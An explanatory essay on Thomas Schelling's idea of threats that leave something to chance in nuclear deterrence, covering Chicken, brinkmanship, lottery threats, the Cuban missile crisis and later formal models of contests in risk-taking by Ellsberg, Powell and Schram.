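# Threats that leave something to chance: using risk to make deterrence credible

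## Why is a threat of mutual disaster hard to believe, and how could chance help?

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create or raise a risk of disaster that the threatening side does not fully control. The idea comes from deterrence theory, which developed after 1945 around the question of how states can get any use out of weapons they would much rather not fire. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, named the idea and gave it its first full statement in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two of the book's chapters deal with chance. One, about threats with a lottery built into them, first appeared in June 1959 as a RAND paper, *Randomization of threats and promises*; the other is the source of the phrase. Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Interest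 in it has risen and fallen since. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, argues that this kind of coercion works less well today, but also observes that China's rise and Russia's invasion of Ukraine have renewed interest in Schelling's approach.

Schelling uses "threat" to mean a declaration that you will respond to someone's behaviour by doing something you would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway. The threatener makes the threat, and the target is the side whose behaviour it is meant to change. The disaster is the outcome that both sides most want to avoid, which in this literature is usually general nuclear war. A threat is credible when the target takes it into account because it seems likely enough to be carried out. Slantchev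 (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, adds that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails.

A threat can be used to deter a target from doing something, or to compel it to do something or undo what it has already done. Schelling introduced the word "compellence" for the second use, for want of a better one, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book. The two uses differ mostly in timing. To deter an advance, a general may only need to burn the bridge behind his own army and wait, indefinitely if necessary. To compel a retreat, he has to start something, as in Schelling's example of a man who sets fire to the grass behind him while the wind blows towards the enemy. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, and the punishment often has to continue *until* the target acts, whereas a deterrent punishment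 comes only *if* the target acts. The threatener must therefore be able to bear whatever he has started for as long as the target takes to comply.

### Why the threat is hard to believe

Suppose two states each have enough well-protected nuclear weapons to strike back after absorbing an attack, so whichever attacks will be destroyed in return. If one demands that the other give up a province or face nuclear attack, the other's leaders can consider what would happen if they refused. The threatening state could either do nothing and go without the province, or attack and lose its own cities. They will expect it to do nothing, so they refuse. Making the threatened punishment worse doesn't help, because both states would suffer. Barash (2020), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, compares such a threat to that of a parent who tells a child to eat her spinach or he will blow up the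 house.

Schelling thought a threat could work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Pedestrians stop lorries by stepping in front of them, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the driver. The threat works if the driver believes that the pedestrian will not, or cannot, get out of the way.

A threat to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack is easy to believe because, as Joshua Pollack points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), vengeance alone is a strong motive. A threat to answer a conventional attack that way is harder to believe, especially if the attack is small and the target, such as an ally, matters less to the threatener than its own survival. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would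 defend France. If Soviet divisions crossed into Western Europe, an American president could keep his promise only by risking American cities that were still unharmed for the sake of somebody else's. The aggressor can make the choice harder still by advancing in steps, each too small to be worth a war. Strategists call these salami tactics, and Slantchev describes how they might have gone in Berlin: first military advisers, then tanks for training, then border incidents, then a closed road.

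### The game of Chicken

Game theorists usually model this predicament as Chicken, in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Slantchev's crisis game has the same structure. States A and B can each escalate or hold back, and each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
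| **A escalates** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each side prefers to escalate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other escalates. The game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In two of them one side escalates and the other submits, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which side does which. In the third, each side chooses at random. If B escalates with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 1 − 6*p* from escalating and −*p* from holding back. These are equal when *p* is one fifth, and the calculation for B is the same. Each side therefore escalates with probability one fifth, so both escalate 4 per cent of the time, and each side's average payoff is −0.2. Slantchev regards this third equilibrium as the reasonable prediction for a real crisis.

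One way out is commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later option of backing down. Suppose B first visibly destroys its ability to hold back. A now faces an opponent certain to escalate, and must choose between −1 and −5. A gives way, and B gets 1 instead of the −0.2 it could have expected. B has gained by having fewer choices, a surprising result that much of Schelling's work explores. His best-known real case is the American garrison in West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside communist East Germany. The garrison's 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting could not stop there.

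But a commitment strong enough to make nuclear war *certain* is dangerous. If A burns its own bridge without noticing that B has already burned the other, both end at −5. The target may also misread the commitment or have lost control of its own forces, and then the threatener must do what it never wanted to do. A government also has trouble making anyone believe in such a commitment. Schelling expected the Soviet leaders to assume that Washington would reconsider and find a way to give them, in his children's phrase, "one more chance".

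### Threatening a risk instead of an act

Schelling proposed threatening a *risk* of disaster instead of the disaster itself. He says that a threatener must normally threaten that they *will* act, because saying they "may" act admits that they can still choose, and the target can guess what they will choose. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control, of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

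The uncertainty then has to come from somewhere outside the threatener's control. Schelling lists chance in the plain sense, accident, the influence of third parties, imperfections in the machinery of decision, and processes that nobody entirely understands. The list is a loose one. Under accident he has in mind false alarms and mechanical failures, which he thought more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side fears that the other may strike first. By imperfect machinery he means something more ordinary than madness: in a hurried decision much depends on who happens to be in the room, which studies are finished, and how an officer with delegated authority reads his orders. (Whether a leader who can still say no has really left anything to chance is a serious objection to all this.)

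Barash, crediting *Arms and Influence*, retells the usual illustration, in which two climbers roped together are quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse and one badly wants the other to give in. If she threatens to jump, he has no reason to take her seriously, because the fall would kill them both. But if she goes right up to the edge and begins to hop about and shuffle her feet, a gust of wind or a lost footing could take them both over. He only has to believe that people on bad ground sometimes slip, not that she wants to die, and he can end the danger by giving in.

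Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down and is irregular enough that neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the risk is. If the brink were a sharp edge, a climber could stand on it safely and decide whether to jump, so a threat to jump would again be hard to believe. Brinkmanship, in his sense, means going out onto the slope while roped to an adversary. When Schelling wrote, the word was only a few years old and derogatory. According to Barash, Adlai Stevenson seems to have used it first, in 1956, against John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State.

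Someone who doesn't believe a threat to jump may still believe a threat to step onto the slope, because a person who would never accept certain death may well accept a small chance of it. A retelling of the story at History News Network describes this as using probability to divide a threat that seemed indivisible. The threatener no longer has to seem willing to destroy itself, only to run a certain amount of risk, and it can prove that willingness by running the risk. Schelling says it cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that events are under control, such as committing more troops, breaking a limit both sides had observed, or taking on a headstrong ally. If nothing happens, that doesn't prove the risk was fake, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette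 doesn't prove the revolver is harmless.

### Three threats that are easily confused

An ordinary threat that might be a bluff also leaves the target guessing. Suppose a state threatens certain retaliation, and the target thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state means it. The target is unsure of the state's intentions, and the state could remove that uncertainty by deciding what it will do. Dulles came close to recommending this kind of uncertainty in 1954, when he wrote that the United States should keep to itself the decision on whether, when and where to respond to aggression. Schelling saw little value in it. If the target advances in small enough steps, it will guess that the threatener would rather tolerate each one than retaliate, and each step that goes unpunished confirms the guess. He thought keeping an enemy guessing made sense only if the enemy was guessing about events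 rather than about the threatener's motives.

A lottery threat is a threat to carry out a punishment with a stated probability below one if the target does not comply. Schelling's example is someone who has a grenade but wishes it were tear gas. He can reduce the threat by setting a percentage chance that the grenade will go off if the other person refuses. The draw takes place only after defiance, so a target who complies faces no danger from it (barring an accident with the grenade), and the right percentage can be calculated. But if a bad number comes up and a person must then pull the pin, the target can doubt, as before, that anyone would do it. Schelling's calculations assume that the threatener has somehow bound itself to honour the draw.

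The two climbers share a risk that begins before anyone has finally refused and lasts until someone gives way. Schelling's purest version is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The threatener sets it down in front of the Russians and shows them that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war, and that nothing can stop it until they meet his demands. Both sides are exposed from the first day, even if the Russians have already decided to comply and merely need time, so the risk must be small. Schelling suggests, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of enormous disaster for each week without compliance. Chance suits compellence so well because a threatener can start a modest risk of catastrophe and leave it running until the other side moves, whereas starting a certain catastrophe would be useless for that purpose.

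Another of his examples makes the same point. A hitchhiker pulls a gun, and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can make this threat only by beginning to carry it out. It works only because there are speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the threat would fail, because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never go to sixty.

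### What the idea was for

Pollack thinks it only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, was entirely about defending West Berlin. Western planners assumed that a full Soviet invasion would defeat the forces of NATO, the American-led alliance, and they had no military answer to a move on the city. The troops were usually justified as a trip wire that would automatically bring the United States into a general war. Many people on both sides of the Atlantic doubted that this would happen.

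Schelling replaced the single wire with a graduated series of them, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war rises as the invader moves from one to the next. The shared risk deters because it starts only if the target attacks and then continues until someone stops. On this view, a small war in Europe could deter the Soviet Union even if the West expected to lose it, since any fighting between the superpowers might grow into a war that neither had chosen. Threatening a risk of all-out war was also less dangerous for the West than threatening the war itself. If the West had threatened certain war and the Russians attacked anyway, through misjudgement or because a satellite's army was already out of hand, it would have to start that war or be caught bluffing. With a threatened one-in-twenty chance, it could carry out the threat and still have nineteen-to-one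 odds of avoiding all-out war. In a 1962 article that Arms Control Wonk summarises, Schelling applied the same reasoning to US nuclear weapons in Europe. He argued that their value lay less in helping to win a land battle than in the danger that a battle fought among them would turn nuclear, first locally and then everywhere.

This reasoning may not describe what Soviet leaders actually thought. Schelling believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but he offered that as his opinion. He said only that one could argue the same about the crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast. He had no Soviet or Chinese records to check either claim against.

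Schelling did not want hair-trigger weapons. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article of December 1960, he called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". This position is compatible, though uneasily, with his proposal to use the risk of war as a threat. The danger he proposed to exploit rises with a confrontation and falls when the other side backs off, whereas a faulty radar that can start a war even when there is no confrontation gives an opponent no reason to behave better. Barash objects to the method itself because, although it may well make a threat more credible, it really does leave something very important to chance and makes both sides less secure.

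## How large must the risk be to deter, and when is it too large to be worth threatening?

How much a threatener has to leave to chance is easiest to work out for a lottery threat, because the threatener states the probability. Schelling did the arithmetic in "Randomization of Promises and Threats", the first of his two chapters on chance. A threatener wants the target to anticipate him correctly, so he doesn't randomize for the reason most familiar to game theorists of the 1950s, which was to keep an opponent in a game of pure conflict from anticipating a player's moves. Schelling used chance to divide things that can't otherwise be divided. A country that needs only some of its eligible men, but needs them for years, drafts them by lottery, and two people who can't make change play double or nothing. In the same way, the man with the grenade can make a smaller threat by threatening only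 a chance of an explosion.

Schelling's reason for limiting the size of a threat is that threats sometimes fail. If an oversized threat works, its maker pays only for the weapon. But the threatener may have misread what the target wants, or the message may not get through. The target may already have committed itself and failed to say so in time, or it may be unable to comply even if it would like to. A threatener committed to certain disaster then has to carry it out.

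### The smallest risk that deters

Take a target deciding whether to defy, and count compliance as zero. If the target defies and escapes the disaster, it gains *g*. If the disaster happens, it loses *h*. When defiance brings disaster with probability *p*, the target can expect (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph* from defying. Complying is at least as good when this comes to zero or less, that is, when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *h*).

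The economists Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath call this the effectiveness condition in *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of their textbook *Games of Strategy*. If *g* is 1 and *h* is 199, the lower limit is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. At that probability the target is indifferent, so a careful threatener would go slightly higher. The worse the disaster is for the target, the smaller the probability needed to deter it, which is why a threatener can use a small risk of nuclear war. Deterrence depends on the target's estimate of *p*.

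### The largest risk worth threatening

The threatener loses *v*, the value of whatever it was protecting, if the target defies and no disaster follows. In the disaster it loses *D*. Suppose that a share *q* of possible targets will defy whatever the risk, and that the rest comply once *p* reaches the lower limit. Suppose also that the threatener is bound to hold the draw if the target defies. It then loses nothing when it meets a target that complies, and *v* + *p*(*D* − *v*) on average when it meets one that doesn't. The expected cost of making the threat is therefore

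*q*[*v* + *p*(*D* − *v*)].

If it makes no threat, every target defies and it loses *v*. The threat is worth making when it costs less than that, which rearranges to

*p* < *v*(1 − *q*)/(*q*(*D* − *v*)).

The textbook calls this the acceptability condition. Schelling's own formulas are the special case in which *g* and *v* are both 1. (A threat that can also go off by accident when the target complies costs more than this.)

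Let *v* be 1, *D* be 201 and *q* be 0.1. The upper limit is then 0.9 divided by 20, or 4.5 per cent. Any probability between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent deters every target that can be deterred and leaves the threatener better off than making no threat. A threat of certain disaster carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 201, or 20.1, to protect a stake worth 1, and it deters no more targets than the half-per-cent threat does. The table keeps the same stakes and varies the share of targets that will defy any threat.

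| Share defying regardless (*q*) | Upper limit on *p* | Expected cost at *p* = 0.5% | Expected cost of threatening certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.02 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 50.25 |
| 40% | 0.75% | 0.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1 | 100.5 |

When half the possible targets are beyond deterring, the upper limit on the risk falls to the lower limit. Any threat big enough to deter the other half then leaves the threatener no better off than giving in at the start. The threat of certain disaster stops being worthwhile much sooner, when *q* reaches *v*/*D*, which here is 1 in 201. So if between about 0.5 and 50 per cent of targets will defy any threat, only a lottery threat is worth making.

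Making the disaster worse for both sides lowers both limits but has little other effect. If it is about ten times as bad, with *h* at 1,999 and *D* at 2,001, the limits for *q* = 0.1 become 0.05 and 0.45 per cent, and the range still closes when half the targets are undeterrable. The threatener only has to set the risk more precisely, which is easy in theory.

### Uncertainty about the target

The upper limit comes entirely from doubt about the target. If *q* were zero, there would be no upper limit, and a threat of certain destruction would work as well as any other. A government that thinks it knows its adversary well will therefore see little reason to threaten a risk of destruction instead of certain destruction, and if it is wrong, it will suffer the full harm of carrying out its threat.

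Schelling acknowledged that a fixed *q* is a special assumption. It implies that targets fall into two sharply different types. In his example, a high enough chance of arrest will stop burglars who steal for money, but no available punishment will stop those who steal for fun. A fixed failure rate makes more sense if the danger is that communication breaks down, since a threat that never arrives fails however large the risk it states. But burglars presumably differ by degrees, so a higher chance of punishment deters more of them.

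In that case the smallest threat that deters anybody may not be the best one. Suppose half of all targets comply at a risk of 0.5 per cent, another 40 per cent comply only at 2 per cent, and the last 10 per cent never comply. With *v* and *D* as before, the 0.5 per cent threat has an expected cost of 1, no better than giving in, while the 2 per cent threat has an expected cost of 0.5. The 2 per cent threat also leads to disaster slightly less often, 0.2 per cent of the time against 0.25 per cent, because far fewer targets defy it, so a threatener who lowers the risk out of caution can make disaster more likely.

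### Putting numbers on 1962

*Brinkmanship* applies both conditions to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it blockaded the island and demanded their removal. The chapter gives each outcome a score, which it calls "very rough guesswork". Compared with a Soviet withdrawal, a moderate Soviet leadership is 6 points better off if it keeps the missiles and 4 points worse off in a war, while the United States is 3 points worse off if the missiles stay and 11 points worse off in a war. A hard-line Soviet leadership prefers war to withdrawal, so no threat works on it.

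With these scores, the lower limit on the risk of war is 60 per cent. The upper limit is 0.375(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is now the probability that the Soviet leaders are hard-liners. (The textbook uses the letters *p* and *q* the other way round.) Threatening certain war is acceptable only if *q* is below 27 per cent, and no threat is both effective and acceptable if *q* is above 38 per cent. The United States needs to threaten a risk of war, rather than certain war, only when *q* is between those two figures.

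President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war "between one out of three and even", and the chapter treats this as his estimate of *q*. That is a stretch, since he was estimating the likelihood of war, while *q* concerns what sort of man Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was. If one accepts it, the two ends of Kennedy's range lead to very different policies. Under the theory, Kennedy should threaten a risk of between 60 and 75 per cent if *q* is one third, but let the missiles stay if it is one half.

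A threat that has to carry a 60 per cent chance of nuclear war hardly seems scaled down. The figure is high because the chapter scores war as only 4 points worse for the moderate Soviet leaders than a humiliating withdrawal. The results are just as sensitive to the American scores. If nuclear war scores −100 for the United States instead of −10, the chapter notes, threatening certain war is acceptable only when *q* is below 3 in 101. If nothing else changes, once *q* exceeds about 5 per cent, no risk is both high enough to deter and low enough to be worth threatening. The exercise shows how the two limits work, but it can't be used to determine what risk would have been right in 1962.

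The chapter also shows how easily a threat can fall outside the range. Suppose Kennedy believes that *q* is 0.35 and arranges a 65 per cent risk, between the lower limit of 60 per cent and an upper limit of about 70. If *q* is really 0.4, the upper limit drops to 56 per cent and the risk is higher than he would have accepted. If the Soviet leaders dislike withdrawal slightly more than he supposed, scoring it at −5 instead of −4, the lower limit rises to 70 per cent and the threat fails. And if an Air Force general exceeds his orders, the true risk may be 80 per cent without Kennedy knowing. The textbook's remedy is to start with a very small risk and raise it until one side gives way. But the other side can raise the risk too, so this is no longer one side's threat with a stated probability.

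Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, argue that a threatener has to give up control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over its probability. They return to the Cuban missile crisis and are more doubtful that anyone could have managed this, since the participants in 1962 couldn't agree on what the probability was. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of one of the crisis working groups, put the chance of war at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as did his immediate superiors. They reasoned that Khrushchev had to back down because the United States had such a large lead in nuclear weapons. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because the leaders had been losing control of events to an extent he hadn't known at the time.

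In the worked example with *q* at 0.1, the top of the range is nine times the bottom. Kennedy's estimate of 20 per cent was at least twenty times that of Ellsberg's group, though they were on the same side and looking at the same crisis. A threatener who can't measure the risk more accurately than that has little hope of deliberately setting it within the range. Dixit and colleagues' newer model drops the assumption that the threatener can do so. Instead, the risk rises each day by itself, and each leader decides only when to concede.

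### A smaller threat is not necessarily a more believable one

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the threatener is bound to hold the draw. If it is instead free to choose after the target defies it, it can either accept the loss of *v* or hold the draw and expect to lose *v* + *p*(*D* − *v*), which is more for every *p* above zero. In the worked example, giving in loses 1, while the expected loss is 2 from a half-per-cent draw and 10 from a 4.5 per cent draw. Lowering *p* reduces the expected loss from the draw, but never below the loss from giving in. If a bad number comes up, the threatener still has to choose between losing 1 and losing 201, as it would with no lottery.

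A target that works this out will ignore the stated probability, and one that is unsure will discount it. If the target thinks there is a chance *r* that the threatener will go through with the whole procedure, it sees a risk of *r* times *p*, which has to reach 0.5 per cent to deter it. A stated risk of 4.5 per cent then deters a target that sees a one-in-nine chance of the threatener going through with it, whereas a stated risk of 0.5 per cent deters only a target with no doubts. A wide gap between the limits therefore allows the threatener to deter a somewhat sceptical target. But if *r* is zero, no stated probability will deter the target, even 100 per cent.

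The size of a threat and its credibility are therefore separate problems. Schelling's arithmetic deals only with size, because it assumes the threatener is already committed. He pointed out that the calculation is the same whether *p* stands for the fraction of a fine or the chance of having to pay all of it. A chance of a large punishment can therefore substitute for a smaller one. If someone threatens to let off tear gas in a room he is standing in but would rather not do it, the target has reason to doubt even this small threat.

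The two problems are easy to confuse. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of Schelling's early strategic work, Wilson (2019) writes that Schelling thought a large threat became more credible once he had split it into probabilistic pieces. Schelling's chapter on randomization gives no reason to believe that. He addresses credibility in the next chapter, where the final decision no longer lies entirely with the threatener. Wilson describes that part of the idea better when he observes that a threatener in full command of itself might waver at the last moment, but "The laws of chance would not." *Brinkmanship* agrees that a threat is not credible if the threatener remains free to decide afterwards, so the threatener must commit to a device that takes the choice away.

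*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models conventional war between nuclear states. A defender chooses how strong an army to keep, a challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight, knowing that any fighting might turn nuclear by accident. Deterrence requires the challenger to expect a war bad enough that attacking isn't worthwhile, and the defender to be willing to fight one. A higher nuclear risk makes war worse for the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight.

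Made-up numbers in Schram's formulas illustrate this. Suppose both sides value the territory at 1 and the running cost of war, including the nuclear danger, is 1.5 for each. The challenger is deterred if the defender would win at least two thirds of conventional wars, and the defender will fight if it would win at least one third, so the defender needs an army that would win two thirds. If extra nuclear risk raises the running cost to 2, an even chance of winning satisfies both conditions, and the defender can save money on its army. At a running cost of 4, a one-quarter chance would deter the challenger, but the defender won't fight with less than a three-quarters chance. It then needs a bigger army than it did at a cost of 1.5, purely to make its willingness to fight believable.

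Schram expects the defender's willingness to fight to be the obstacle mostly where neither side cares greatly about the territory, and suggests that this is why the West relied on nuclear risk to defend West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam. A defender who fights in this model may keep the territory, whereas someone who threatens Schelling's lottery recovers nothing by holding it after the target has defied the threat, and so has less reason to go ahead.

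Repetition could give a country a reason to carry out a threat that risks war. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study an aggressor who demands regular payments from a weaker country and cannot commit itself to anything. If the aggressor can only start a war that would also hurt it, it gets nothing. If it can repeatedly take some visible step that has a small probability of leading to war, it may be able to extract nearly everything the victim would pay to avoid war. The aggressor runs the risk each time the victim withholds a payment, because otherwise the victim would learn that it never has to pay. Suppose war would permanently cost the aggressor 100 a year and the payments bring in 2 a year. Running the risk is then better than losing the payments as long as each step carries less than about a 2 per cent chance of war.

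A real-life example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade England. Publishing them all would have ruined him along with the king, so at first the French court found his demands ridiculous. Then he published a pamphlet with a few short extracts from the letters, and France let him stay in England and paid him an allowance.

This works only if the aggressor can keep repeating the threat. Schwarz and Sonin note that if a blackmailer can do harm only once, or any fixed number of times, the victim has no reason to pay. Even when the threat can be repeated, the model has other equilibria, including some in which the aggressor occasionally runs the risk and war sometimes follows. The model also assumes that once the aggressor acts, war either breaks out or doesn't, without anyone choosing it. The fear of losing future payments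 can explain why someone would keep holding draws, but not why he would pull the pin after losing one.

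## Who wins a contest in risk-taking, in theory and in the historical record?

When both sides can raise the risk, the outcome depends on how much risk each side will tolerate. Ellsberg called this limit the critical risk in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968).

Take a side for which winning is worth 10, yielding −10 and disaster −990. Suppose it is sure to win if it stands firm and the disaster doesn't happen first. With a risk *r* of disaster, it can expect 10(1 − *r*) − 990*r*, or 10 − 1,000*r*. Yielding gives it −10. The two are equal when *r* is 2 per cent, so it will run a risk of up to 2 per cent and no more. In general,

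critical risk = (value of winning − value of yielding) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

The most risk a side is willing to run equals the smallest risk that deters it, *g*/(*g* + *h*), because deterring a side means confronting it with at least that much risk.

Now suppose the opponent puts the same values on winning and on disaster, but yielding is worth −40 to it, perhaps because its leaders have staked their careers on the dispute. Its critical risk is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. If both sides know these numbers, the contest never starts. The first side knows that its opponent won't yield until the risk reaches 5 per cent, which is more than the first side is willing to run for the prize. The first side would have to back down before then, so it does better to yield at once and avoid the danger.

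A side can raise its own critical risk by making it more painful to back down. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible: putting up a forfeit, binding oneself irrevocably, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. If the first side puts up a forfeit by publicly staking 30 points on not giving way, yielding is worth −40 to it as well, and its critical risk also rises to 5 per cent. But this only helps if the other side notices the stake and believes it is worth 30. Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art because he thought such estimates were so subjective.

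### Danger comes from not knowing who will yield

The American political scientist Robert Powell built many of the standard models of these contests. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) uses "resolve" for the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state will run in order to prevail, which is Ellsberg's critical risk. He points out that if two states both know which of them is more resolved, even without exact figures, the less resolved one has nothing to gain by starting a crisis. A crisis therefore requires each side to think it may well be the more resolved.

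In Powell's simplest model, the risk of disaster rises for as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides only how far to let it rise before quitting. He compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays the second-highest bid. If one state would hold on until the risk reached 4 per cent and the other until it reached 7, the first quits at 4 per cent and both have run that risk. Nobody would enter such an auction knowing they would lose, but a bidder who doesn't know has to weigh the chance that the other is about to drop out against the danger of staying a little longer.

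Count yielding as zero again, so that winning is worth *g* and disaster costs *h*. Once the accumulated risk has reached *r*, letting it rise by a further small amount *e* brings disaster with probability *e*/(1 − *r*). A state should stay in as long as *g*, multiplied by the chance that its opponent quits in that interval, is at least *he*/(1 − *r*). Suppose each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. If both follow this rule, a state with resolve *R* quits when the accumulated risk reaches

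1 − (1 − 5*R*)⁰·²⁵ / (1 − *R*)¹·²⁵.

| Resolve | Accumulated risk at which the state quits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4.1% |
| 15% | 13.4% |
| 18% | 27.9% |

Most of these states quit well before the risk reaches their resolve, because staying longer improves their chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The state in the last row is more worrying. With a resolve of 18 per cent, it would have refused a 28 per cent risk at the start, even in return for certain victory. But if the crisis drags on, it ends up running that risk, because at each point it considers only whether the next small step is worth taking, not the danger it has already survived.

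Few crises in this example get that far, because the less resolved state backs down first. A state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs an average risk of disaster of about 2.6 per cent. The figure is about 1.5 per cent in Powell's own illustration, which has the same even odds that the opponent's resolve is 10 per cent or less but a different spread of beliefs. Two states picked at random from the range in the table would meet disaster about 3.4 per cent of the time, but never if each knew the other's resolve.

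The danger is therefore greatest when it is least clear which state is more resolved. If a state first thinks its opponent is weak and then comes to think it is tougher, the risk of disaster rises and then falls, because the state eventually expects to lose and stays out of the contest. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed that if the risk climbs faster, both states back down sooner and run the same total risk as before.

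Leaders in this model need not be bold. Powell argues that a leader can hate every increase in risk and still accept it because backing down looks worse. He thinks critics have often misunderstood this point. Richard Betts, for instance, described Schelling's strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach" in a study of nuclear crises. If Powell is right, the caution of most real leaders is not by itself evidence against the model.

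### The more resolved side can lose

In Powell's 2003 model, a state holds on longer if it is more resolved or if others believe it is tough, and it backs down sooner if it believes its opponent is tough. A less resolved state with a reputation for toughness can therefore outlast a more resolved state that others believe is weak.

Powell's earlier models, in which two states bargain in turns and each is unsure of the other's resolve, produce stranger results. On its turn, a state can quit, launch an all-out attack, or stay in and let the risk rise by another step. Attacking is worse than quitting because the victim could always retaliate, so each state chooses between quitting and taking one more step. Each learns something about its opponent when the opponent stays in. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails,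 and that some states become more likely to escalate when their adversary's resolve is greater. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, also found that extra resolve can lower a state's chance of prevailing and can leave it worse off on average. He concluded that it is misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

A simpler game shows how greater resolve could hurt a state. In Slantchev's version of Chicken, each side escalates with probability one fifth, and each gets its way 16 per cent of the time. Suppose yielding comes to cost A 2 instead of 1, which raises its critical risk from a third to a half. A is now willing to choose at random between escalating and yielding only if B escalates a quarter of the time. B's payoffs haven't changed, so A still escalates one time in five. A now gets its way 15 per cent of the time and B 20 per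 cent, and A's average payoff falls from −0.2 to −0.5. This result holds only because each side sets its odds to suit the other's payoffs, which is a demanding assumption about governments. Still, it shows why a state cannot assume that caring more will help it, since an opponent who expects it to care more may behave differently.

Two more of the 1988 results matter for policy. Clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable, so a hotline or a frank exchange of views may not reduce the danger. Crises over severe conflicts of interest are also less likely than crises over milder ones. The 2003 model fits common sense better, since a state's expected payoff in it always rises when others think the state more resolved. The two models give states different options, and real crises have no fixed rules that would settle which model is closer.

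### How much force to bring

In all these models, the balance of military strength plays almost no part. States compete only in their willingness to run a risk that grows as if by itself. Powell also asked where this risk comes from if leaders can still refuse to escalate. Real governments, however, decide how much force to send. An army is more likely than a battalion both to win and to set off an escalation that nobody can stop.

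Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk, in which a larger force is more likely to succeed but can carry a greater risk of nuclear war. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a challenger gains 10 if it seizes a piece of territory and loses 990 in a nuclear war. A small force has a 40 per cent chance of success and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war, so it is worth about 3 on average. A large force has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the large force carries a 0.2 per cent risk, it is worth about 6 and the challenger sends it. If it carries a 1 per cent risk, it is worth about −2 and the challenger sends the small force instead.

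A sharper trade-off therefore makes large attacks less likely and small ones more likely. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which starting a small war may seem safer when a large one would be more dangerous. Powell also found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Powell's challenger limits its force because it fears the risk itself, unlike an aggressor using salami tactics.

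*Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the same trade-off to explain when conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state. In Schelling's account, conventional forces matter mainly because fighting could get out of hand. *Threading the Needle* argues that a challenger does better with a limited option that lets it achieve something on the battlefield without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect, because such an option leaves less to chance.

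Schram, whose model showed that nuclear risk can force a defender to keep a larger army, disagrees with Powell about how force and risk are connected. In Powell's 2015 model, more force always means more risk. Schram assumes that risk depends on how long the fighting lasts, since every extra week gives soldiers time to misread a map and radar operators time to misread a screen. Wars between equals last longest. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the rate at which such a war ends conventionally is α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α is a constant, and the rate at which it turns nuclear is *n*. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is then

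*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

With *n* at 0.01 and α at 0.25, the chance is about 1 per cent when the two armies are equal and 0.36 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A defender who expects to fight anyway may therefore send either a very large force or a very small one to end the war quickly.

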